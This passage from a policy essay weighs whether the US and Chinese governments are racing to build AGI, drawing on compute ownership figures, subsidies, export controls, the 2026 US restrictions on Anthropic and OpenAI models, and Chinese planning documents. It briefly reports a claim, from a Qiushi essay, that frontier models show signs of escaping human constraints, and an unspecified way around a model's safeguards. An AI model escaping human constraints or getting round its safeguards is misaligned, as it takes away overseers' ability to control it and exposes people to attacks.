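The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so adding one large machine could shift the shares. But governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so the private share is probably even higher than 80%. Government agencies can also use machines they don't own by renting them from companies through the cloud.

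Epoch AI has since estimated who bought the chips, using chipmakers' revenue, analysts' estimates and media reports. This covers far more of the market than a list of known machines. The two sources are not fully independent, because most of the people who compiled the 2025 dataset had ties to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

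Epoch AI does not give a separate figure for governments. Their share must be part of the remaining 24% or so, which also includes xAI, smaller cloud companies and every other business that buys its own chips. The "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States promote made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but even these appear to belong mostly to companies.

Models show the same pattern as chips. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, industry produced about 60% of notable models in 2023, nearly 90% in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025.

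Companies that build frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These few suppliers could therefore slow two of the leading developers considerably, although they would lose some of their largest customers. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while building rival models, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Someone intent only on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to supply competitors, so Musk and Google's managers evidently want the income as well.

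### China

Private and public money are harder to separate in China. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon plans to spend more than four times that in 2026 alone. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly planned about $23 billion of capital spending for 2026.

State money mostly goes to other parts of the industry. In 2024 China's government set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). That month the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over five years, but much of this is loans, and it covers the entire AI supply chain. Local governments add smaller subsidies. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing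 time, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

In total, the Chinese state may invest more in AI than China's technology companies do. Bank of America analysts estimated in June 2025 that AI-related investment in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion coming from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies. This was a forecast, and the line between state and commercial spending is unclear because state-owned telephone operators also build data centres for paying customers. If the forecast was roughly right, the Chinese state is a major funder of AI infrastructure, unlike the US government. But even the upper estimate of $98 billion for all Chinese investment that year is less than the $113 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta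 and Microsoft spent between July and September 2025.

Chinese developers of frontier models have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best known, raised about $560 million and $620 million when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors, about 25 times what the two had raised together. City governments had invested in Zhipu before the share sale, but in amounts closer to $100 million than to $1 billion. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also runs, funded the work that made DeepSeek well known.

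More money would not have solved these companies' main problem, since US export controls kept them from buying the best chips. Brookings reports that when the United States relaxed the controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is evidence that Beijing is not trying to reach AGI as soon as possible, since a government with that goal would probably have let its companies buy the better chips. Beijing may still be interested in AGI, because a government that expects a long contest might prefer to build up its own suppliers first.

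### State help that the totals leave out

Spending figures understate the importance of governments, because much of what a data centre needs depends on official decisions. Electricity is the clearest example. Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main limit on AI supercomputers. If past trends continued, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy supply and transmission as the "core binding constraints" on data centres outside China, and recommends faster permits and grid connections, both of which officials grant.

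The US government has used these powers mostly to speed up construction. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to issue permits for large data centres faster and to make federal land available for them. That November the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. When Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted those going to US data centres. The government also supports AI in its own laboratories, for instance through the Genesis Mission.

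The most valuable help may come through the tax system. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the first year, instead of about a fifth under the ordinary schedule. In the latest quarter, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share applied to the four companies' $740 billion, they would buy $481 billion of such equipment in 2026. At a 21% tax rate, deducting the other four-fifths in the first year too would postpone about $81 billion of tax (481 × 0.8 × 0.21).

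This estimate is probably too high, because equipment abroad doesn't qualify and a company needs enough profit to use the deduction. The Treasury should also collect most of the money in later years, so the help is more like an interest-free loan than a gift. Still, the estimated amount is about 19 times federal AI research spending in 2025. Counting it as public money would reduce the ratio in the table from 180 to about 9 (740 ÷ 85).

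The government has limited its support for AI companies, which have had to find their own lenders. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres.

Nobody knows how much slower the companies would build without the government help they get. They would presumably still build a lot, given how much they already spend. But if officials refused permits and grid connections, the companies could not run a large data centre on the public grid, however much they spent. On this evidence, the US government speeds up construction and, together with state and local authorities, holds something close to a veto over it on US soil.

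### Stargate and the Manhattan Project

Stargate is a private project, but it is easy to mistake for a government one because Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined him. The companies intended to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. Trump didn't offer federal money, but he promised to use emergency declarations to help them get enough electricity. Builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

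Some of the money for Stargate, though, came from a state. The founding investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The state money therefore came from Abu Dhabi, not the United States, although Trump announced the project. The investment depended on the power of the companies and their backers, while any emergency declaration would depend on Trump's. His endorsement may have made it easier to raise money, but it is unclear by how much.

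By contrast, the US government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, spending about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Companies did much of the work, but the government owned the factories. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of US economic output. The $740 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 equals more than 2% of output.

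The government was also the only customer for the bomb, so the project would have ended if President Roosevelt had stopped paying for it. Frontier AI has over a billion users and many thousands of business customers. If Congress cancelled all federal funding for AI research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hardly have to change their plans. To slow them down, the government would have to use its power over laws, permits and chips.

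## What US government documents and decisions show

Only one of the main US strategy documents on AI since 2021 calls for a race to AGI, and it came from an advisory commission that had no power to start one. Most of the others call for wider use of AI or for a general technological lead over China in chips, models and companies.

These aims require different policies. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would concentrate chips, money and researchers on a few developers. If it wanted a general lead, it would spread its effort over many technologies and try to hold its rivals back in all of them. If it wanted diffusion, it would focus more on how quickly hospitals and army units adopt existing models than on who trains the next one. Some policies, such as faster permits for data centres, serve all three aims, so the most useful evidence comes from decisions where they conflict.

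### From the 2021 commission to Biden's memorandum

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, in 2018. In their final report, the commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China and asked for billions of dollars of public money, The Washington Times (2021) reported. But they did not think the competition had a finish line. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* rejects the comparison with the race to the Moon and describes AI as "a field of fields", Thomas Edison's phrase for electricity. The commissioners planned for a general lead in AI and for its widespread use. They wanted the country to be "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, which meant putting AI systems to use as well as inventing them.

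In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and other companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. The official purpose was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A government racing to AGI would want these controls, but so would one that wanted a general lead, and AGI was hardly a topic in Washington at the time, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) treats the controls as part of a longer turn against China, which began in Trump's first term with tariffs and a ban on government purchases from the Chinese company Huawei.

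Biden's main strategy document on military AI was a national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25. It aimed to lead the world in developing safe AI, use AI for national security, and shape international rules. When Sullivan presented it, he warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage if rivals put theirs to use faster.

In private, some of these officials expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that he disliked the term but that systems fitting it would probably arrive within a couple of years. He considered staying ahead fundamental to US national security. His remarks agree with the Axios account, in which the Biden team's every move was ultimately about keeping China from winning. Sullivan also told Axios, days before leaving office, that private companies were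 developing AI outside the government's control. Biden's officials thus believed much of the race narrative, but they tried to manage a race that companies were running rather than start a government programme to build AGI.

Katzke and Futerman reached a similar judgement in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), at the end of Biden's term. They thought the idea of a government race to superintelligence was gaining influence in US politics but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. The dominant view was still that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which they argue doesn't require racing to superintelligence.

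### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it. The first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The list defines AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

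They proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress would also tell the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest ordering priority, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before all lower-priority ones. The rating would have mattered more than the contracts because it would have let the government decide who gets scarce chips and electrical equipment first. Even this programme would have relied on private companies to do much of the work.

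Reuters reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, and has since become a senior State Department official.

Congress has not created the programme, even though Axios (2025) described a "broad bipartisan appetite" to outcompete China after two commissioners discussed the proposal with the outlet the following February. Instead, in the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study AGI, which the deputy defense secretary and the second-highest military officer lead together (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The committee has no mandate to build anything. It must work out how the Pentagon should evaluate,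 adopt and control systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, how commanders could override them, and whether adversaries are trying to build them. It must meet at least every three months, and the section that created it expires at the end of 2027.

The rest of the act is closer to the usual priorities. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions and say many concern faster adoption. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has also broadened its attention. *Two Loops* (2026), its working paper on China's open models, warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the resulting data, even if US controls limit its compute for training. The working paper doesn't cancel the commission's recommendation, but its argument is about diffusion rather than who reaches AGI first.

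### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Trump's officials talk about a race more openly than Biden's did, and they mean a race for more than AGI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They wanted the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems, but they said the bottleneck was slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and fields such as health care, rather than a shortage of good models. They left innovation mainly to private companies, while the government would remove rules, speed up construction and promote exports. However, one recommendation, that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, suggests concern about a race at the frontier.

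By 27 August 2026, the government had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and carried out another 54 in part, according to the Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The audit found many task forces, guidelines and requests for information, but no finished data centres or new power supply attributable to the plan. The Wilson Center blames the difficulty of building anything in America, though the government behaved differently during the Manhattan Project.

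Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to science, by executive order in November 2025 and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and research data in a single platform, train scientific models on the data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in December 2025, and so far it is more their customer and partner than their competitor.

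The Genesis Mission could become more than that, because it is giving the government experience running its own large AI projects. In June 2026, Trump extended its work to national security in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance under Biden to speed of adoption.

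Most of its instructions are about acquiring models that companies have already built. Agencies must make the best commercial models available to national security staff "without delay", and should develop their own only where a commercial product is unsuitable. They must also close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to soldiers and intelligence officers. This suggests that in mid-2026 an ordinary subscriber could have better AI than a US intelligence officer, which would be strange if the government were racing to AGI. However, the public text is not the whole policy, because Trump also ordered a classified annex. He also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and help for companies in protecting their models from theft.

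Trump's advisers have disagreed about whether AGI is close. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a "distraction". That view suited a White House that opposed regulation, because the case for regulating AI is stronger when people expect AI to be more powerful. Vance had been less dismissive. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him in May 2025 whether the United States would pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, without making clear what winning would mean.

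### Selling chips to China

Trump's decisions about chip exports are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's export rules. It reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the chips.

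In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power. In return, the US government would take a 25% cut. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of chips, including H200s.

The Senate's version of the 2026 defence act included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting to China. Lawmakers dropped the requirement in December 2025. The White House had reportedly resisted it, according to an article from The Hill reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a milder protection, capping Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half the volume it sells in the United States.

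Trump probably would not have let China buy chips for building AGI in return for a quarter of the price if he had believed that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Sacks argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business away from Huawei. That argument is reasonable if the goal is to win the world market, but much weaker if the goal is to build AGI first, because dependence on American chips does not make them less useful for training models. Trade is another possible explanation. China had announced sweeping controls on its rare earth exports in October 2025, and Trump wanted a deal. If he did exchange chips for minerals, a lead in AI was only one of several things he wanted.

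But Trump only partly eased the controls. His December announcement did not cover Nvidia's newest chips, and the Wilson Center found in August 2026 that his administration had not yet made "major revisions" to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment.

By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a racer would both slow its rivals and avoid restraints on itself. Neither Biden nor Trump fully did both. Biden used chip controls to slow rivals but also introduced safety reporting rules for American developers. Trump repealed those rules on his first day back in office and then loosened the chip controls on China.

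### The restrictions of summer 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

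Officials had acted on a report from Amazon, which is both a part-owner and a competitor of Anthropic, about a way around Fable's safeguards. They took it to Anthropic's leaders but felt dismissed, according to Axios. They feared that attackers could use the models to discover unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) counters that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But it also predicted that the same standard, if the government applied it to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", including those of its competitors.

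In its order, the Commerce Department treated access to an AI model as an export for the first time. It justified this partly by the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. It also mentions speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

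The government's next step makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole explanation. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, and a source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model". Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's voluntary limit with the order that Anthropic had to obey, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to agree, because it had just seen what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

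These restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department withdrew the whole order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was no longer tenable, even as the administration publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI.

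At least for a few weeks, US officials put security ahead of speed. Part of the Anthropic order fits a race well, since a government that was racing would also want to keep its best models away from foreigners. But it would be much less likely to lock some of a leading developer's own researchers out of those models, or to hold back GPT-5.6 from American customers.

Both interventions slowed the release of models, but neither stopped a company from training its next one, and a developer that can't sell a model can still use it internally to help build a better one. The order therefore shows that the government can, within hours, block people from using frontier AI, but not whether it would use its powers against development or whether the courts would let it.

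### Winning without AGI, or racing through companies

One reading of this record is that the US government wants to win a broad technological and commercial contest and has no particular interest in AGI. On this view, officials support frontier developers for the same reasons they support chipmakers and power companies, and AGI, if it comes, will be a by-product of a policy aimed mainly at growth, exports and military strength.

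The other reading is that the government is racing to AGI through private companies. It wouldn't need a Manhattan Project, because the companies are already racing one another with their own money. It only has to remove regulations, help the companies guard their secrets, buy their products and keep the newest chips from China, and it does all of these things. This reading fits what Trump told Axios a week after the order against Anthropic, that he didn't want to shut the company down because the United States was beating China "by a lot". He evidently regards Anthropic as part of the American side, even though he had recently thought it might be a security threat.

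On balance, the chip sales favour the first reading, because they are the clearest case in which the two aims conflicted, and Trump chose the aim that had little to do with AGI. But he made the H200 decision a year ago, six months before his officials began to treat frontier models as too dangerous to release freely, and they may take AGI more seriously now.

Some future decisions would reveal more about the government's aims than another strategy document. If the government used a DX rating, or its emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, to direct chips and electricity to a few developers for training, that would be strong evidence of racing. Trump has mentioned the act in connection with Anthropic, but as a way to discipline the company rather than speed it up. Officials' reactions to a company that chooses to slow down would also be evidence. If they want only a general lead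 over China, they can tolerate the delay as long as another American company stays ahead. If they are racing to AGI, we should expect them to press the company to resume or to shift contracts to its competitors.

Government ownership would be harder to interpret. Policymakers have started to discuss taking stakes in AI companies, but the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats this mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. A stake that gave officials a say over what a company trains, and how fast, would give them more direct influence over the race.

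Watching data centres is unlikely to settle the question, because a superintelligence project that runs inside commercial companies and shares their chips with paying customers isn't easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish, which may be true of a separate government project. Contracts and official orders would reveal more, except where they are secret.

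The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of its report, which must be public, should provide some evidence. The second reading will become much more plausible if the committee recommends that the Pentagon acquire AGI before anyone else does, and the first reading will if the committee is mostly concerned with how to adopt and control whatever the companies build.

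## What Chinese official documents say about AGI

Outsiders can check Helberg's claim to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" against the plans that China's leaders publish. Those plans rarely mention AGI, and never with a deadline or a budget. People also disagree about what the few mentions mean, because the Chinese term for AGI has a second, more modest meaning.

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean "general" as in "general-purpose". An official who calls for more 通用人工智能 could therefore want a machine that equals the best human minds, or something like ChatGPT, which handles many tasks where older systems each handled one.

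### The texts from 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set a goal for China to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. China's leaders were thus already competing, but for leadership in AI as a whole rather than for AGI in particular.

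The plan's one clear candidate for a reference to AGI is a phrase in a box of research topics, at the end of the first of eight headings. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and treats it as the start of a state effort to build AGI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists on Chinese technology policy, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". It mistranslates "mathematical models" as "data models", but its translators were working years before the present dispute and evidently saw no reference to human-level machines. The State Council also wanted research on systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", which sounds more like AGI, but the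 passage is about hybrid systems in which people and machines work together.

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead the Communist Party, used the term 通用人工智能 at a meeting in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. It called for attention to developing the technology, for an "innovation ecosystem" and for precautions against risk. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, China's top leaders had not used the term before. State media often explain such announcements, and a couple of months later an opinion article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI. The article was about systems that can do many tasks rather than ones that can outthink people.

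Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, and people on both sides of the dispute cite it. In *China's AI Strategy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which urged officials to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Jamestown quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and sees a tacit endorsement of AGI. The Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, has no word for "decisive", and "seize the initiative" would be closer. Rinehart's summary, "adoption over AGI", also slightly oversimplifies, because Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory as well as for applications. But neither Rinehart nor Jamestown quotes Xi using the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能.

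In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI+ plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*. The plan aims for AI agents and new AI devices to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, describes these numbers as signals that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts, rather than as actual targets. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But "applied AGI" is Jamestown's own phrase. The passages it quotes are about scientific models, AI agents and companies that build their business around AI, and the plan's 70% and 90% figures are about how widely AI is used.

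The clearest mention of AGI came in March 2026, when China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). One sentence in chapter 12 encourages innovation in AI agents, robotics and related fields, and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for 通用人工智能"). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the 2017 item meant something other than AGI.

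Translators disagree here too. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), prefers "general-purpose AI" because the Chinese term describes what the tool can be used for, whereas American definitions of AGI compare the machine with people. But Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its own English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The surrounding text supports both translations. The document's next sentence uses 通用 to describe general-purpose models as opposed to models for a single industry. But China already has many general-purpose models and would not need to explore paths to them, so the planners were probably thinking of something beyond today's chatbots, though not necessarily a machine that outperforms people at everything.

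The planners promise to "fully implement" AI+, but only to "explore" paths to AGI. Euclera's English version, *15th Five Year Plan*, has "actively exploring", but "actively" is not in the Chinese. The planners call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies, but don't list AI models among their examples. When they write about seizing the commanding heights of AI, they mean its use in industry. They give more specific instructions for nuclear fusion than for AGI, including experiments with burning plasma. Their boldest wording is in the part on brain science, where they want to "build" a brain-inspired general intelligence system, but they don't explain what it should be able to do.

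The five-year plan gives AGI half a sentence, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan* argues that this mention will commit resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on such priorities. That may be true of the plan's main goals, but Costigan points out that AGI was missing from the government's work report for 2026. The premier presented that report, which sets priorities for a single year, at the same meeting of the legislature. If officials had considered AGI urgent, it would probably have appeared there.

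Chinese officials' warnings about AI have become stronger. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found that the only concrete harms the plan mentioned were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

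The Qiushi essay is some evidence that at least some people near the top of the Party take superintelligence seriously. But people who fear losing control of AI have reason to slow down as well as to try to build superintelligence first, and an essay in a Party journal doesn't show that the Politburo has decided to do either.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and considered current methods a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also thought it unclear whether China's top leaders considered AGI, as Americans define it, desirable. They wrote that the leaders want AI mainly because they need a new source of growth as the old one, cheap exports, runs out.

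Rinehart also infers from China's calm that its policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI. At an event in Washington, an audience member had wondered why AI had not destabilised US-China relations more. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about transforming the economy, he ought to find the US lead "nearly intolerable". The argument is good but not conclusive, because Xi might be alarmed and see no advantage in showing it, or might expect China to catch up.

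Jamestown's best argument is that China can pursue diffusion and AGI together. Widespread use of AI brings in money, data and political support, which help frontier research, and that research produces better models to spread. This is plausible, so a long list of plans for AI in factories and hospitals can't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* puts diffusion first in its account of the five-year plan, but it contrasts this with focusing "exclusively" on frontier innovation, which leaves room for frontier work.

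Jamestown is less convincing when it finds AGI in texts that don't mention it. It describes Xi's first Politburo session on AI, in 2018, as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". Xi had told scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs, but a leader might ask the same of any science, so his words are weak evidence of an AGI programme.

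The evidence outside the national plans is firmer, because public bodies in China fund research whose leaders openly describe it as a search for AGI. The best-known example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. The institute's own brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (World Robot Conference, 2026), reports that BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI in 2023 and that Zhu started a training programme with the education ministry's support. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's city government mentioned her in its annual work report.

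Other local governments have AGI programmes. Beijing's measures of May 2023 included "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), and national planners used almost the same phrase three years later. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI, and more than 300 teams entered a national competition that it co-hosted. Jamestown argues that the idea moved from local trials to national policy, and the similar wording supports this. But ChinaTalk notes that the detailed provisions of the local programmes mostly cover uses such as health care, government services and self-driving cars. Some local officials may use the label "general AI" simply because it attracts money.

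Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that AGI is a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and institutes, "and the national government". For that sentence, they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and their own earlier study of Chinese research institutions, but no government plan. Elsewhere they cite the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state body that funds basic research and included several topics in a guide to AGI research for 2025. They define AGI by comparison with human skills, so they mean more than general-purpose AI.

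Their main example is the inland city of Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform there for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second group, led by Peking University and with Zhu as its chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements. The researchers also hope that AI will learn from the simulator and from real data about the city, somewhat as a child learns from its surroundings. Zhu thinks this could lead to AGI with much less data than American companies use.

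The project is real, but Wuhan has little computing power by frontier standards. The AI computing centre that hosts the city's flagship model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equivalent to roughly 400 H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. Hannas and colleagues expected all of Wuhan's computing centres to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s. That is less than 2% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using by the end of that year. Wuhan is not a serious competitor if large-scale training is the way to AGI, but the comparison is irrelevant if Zhu is right that AGI needs little data and few chips.

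Hannas and colleagues show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and fund research on it, but a state can do both without racing. Governments have funded nuclear fusion research for decades, for example, without believing that the first country to succeed would rule the rest.

### What the government and the laboratories have done

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, particularly on government policy. The Skeptic relied mostly on what officials had done, above all the lack of any concerted effort to pool chips.

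China's earlier AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects rather than on one large cluster of chips. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a priority for funding, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described would set up data centres with only 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, when xAI had 200,000 in one place. The 2026 five-year plan suggests more interest in scale, but the planners promised only to study whether to build "ultra-large" clusters.

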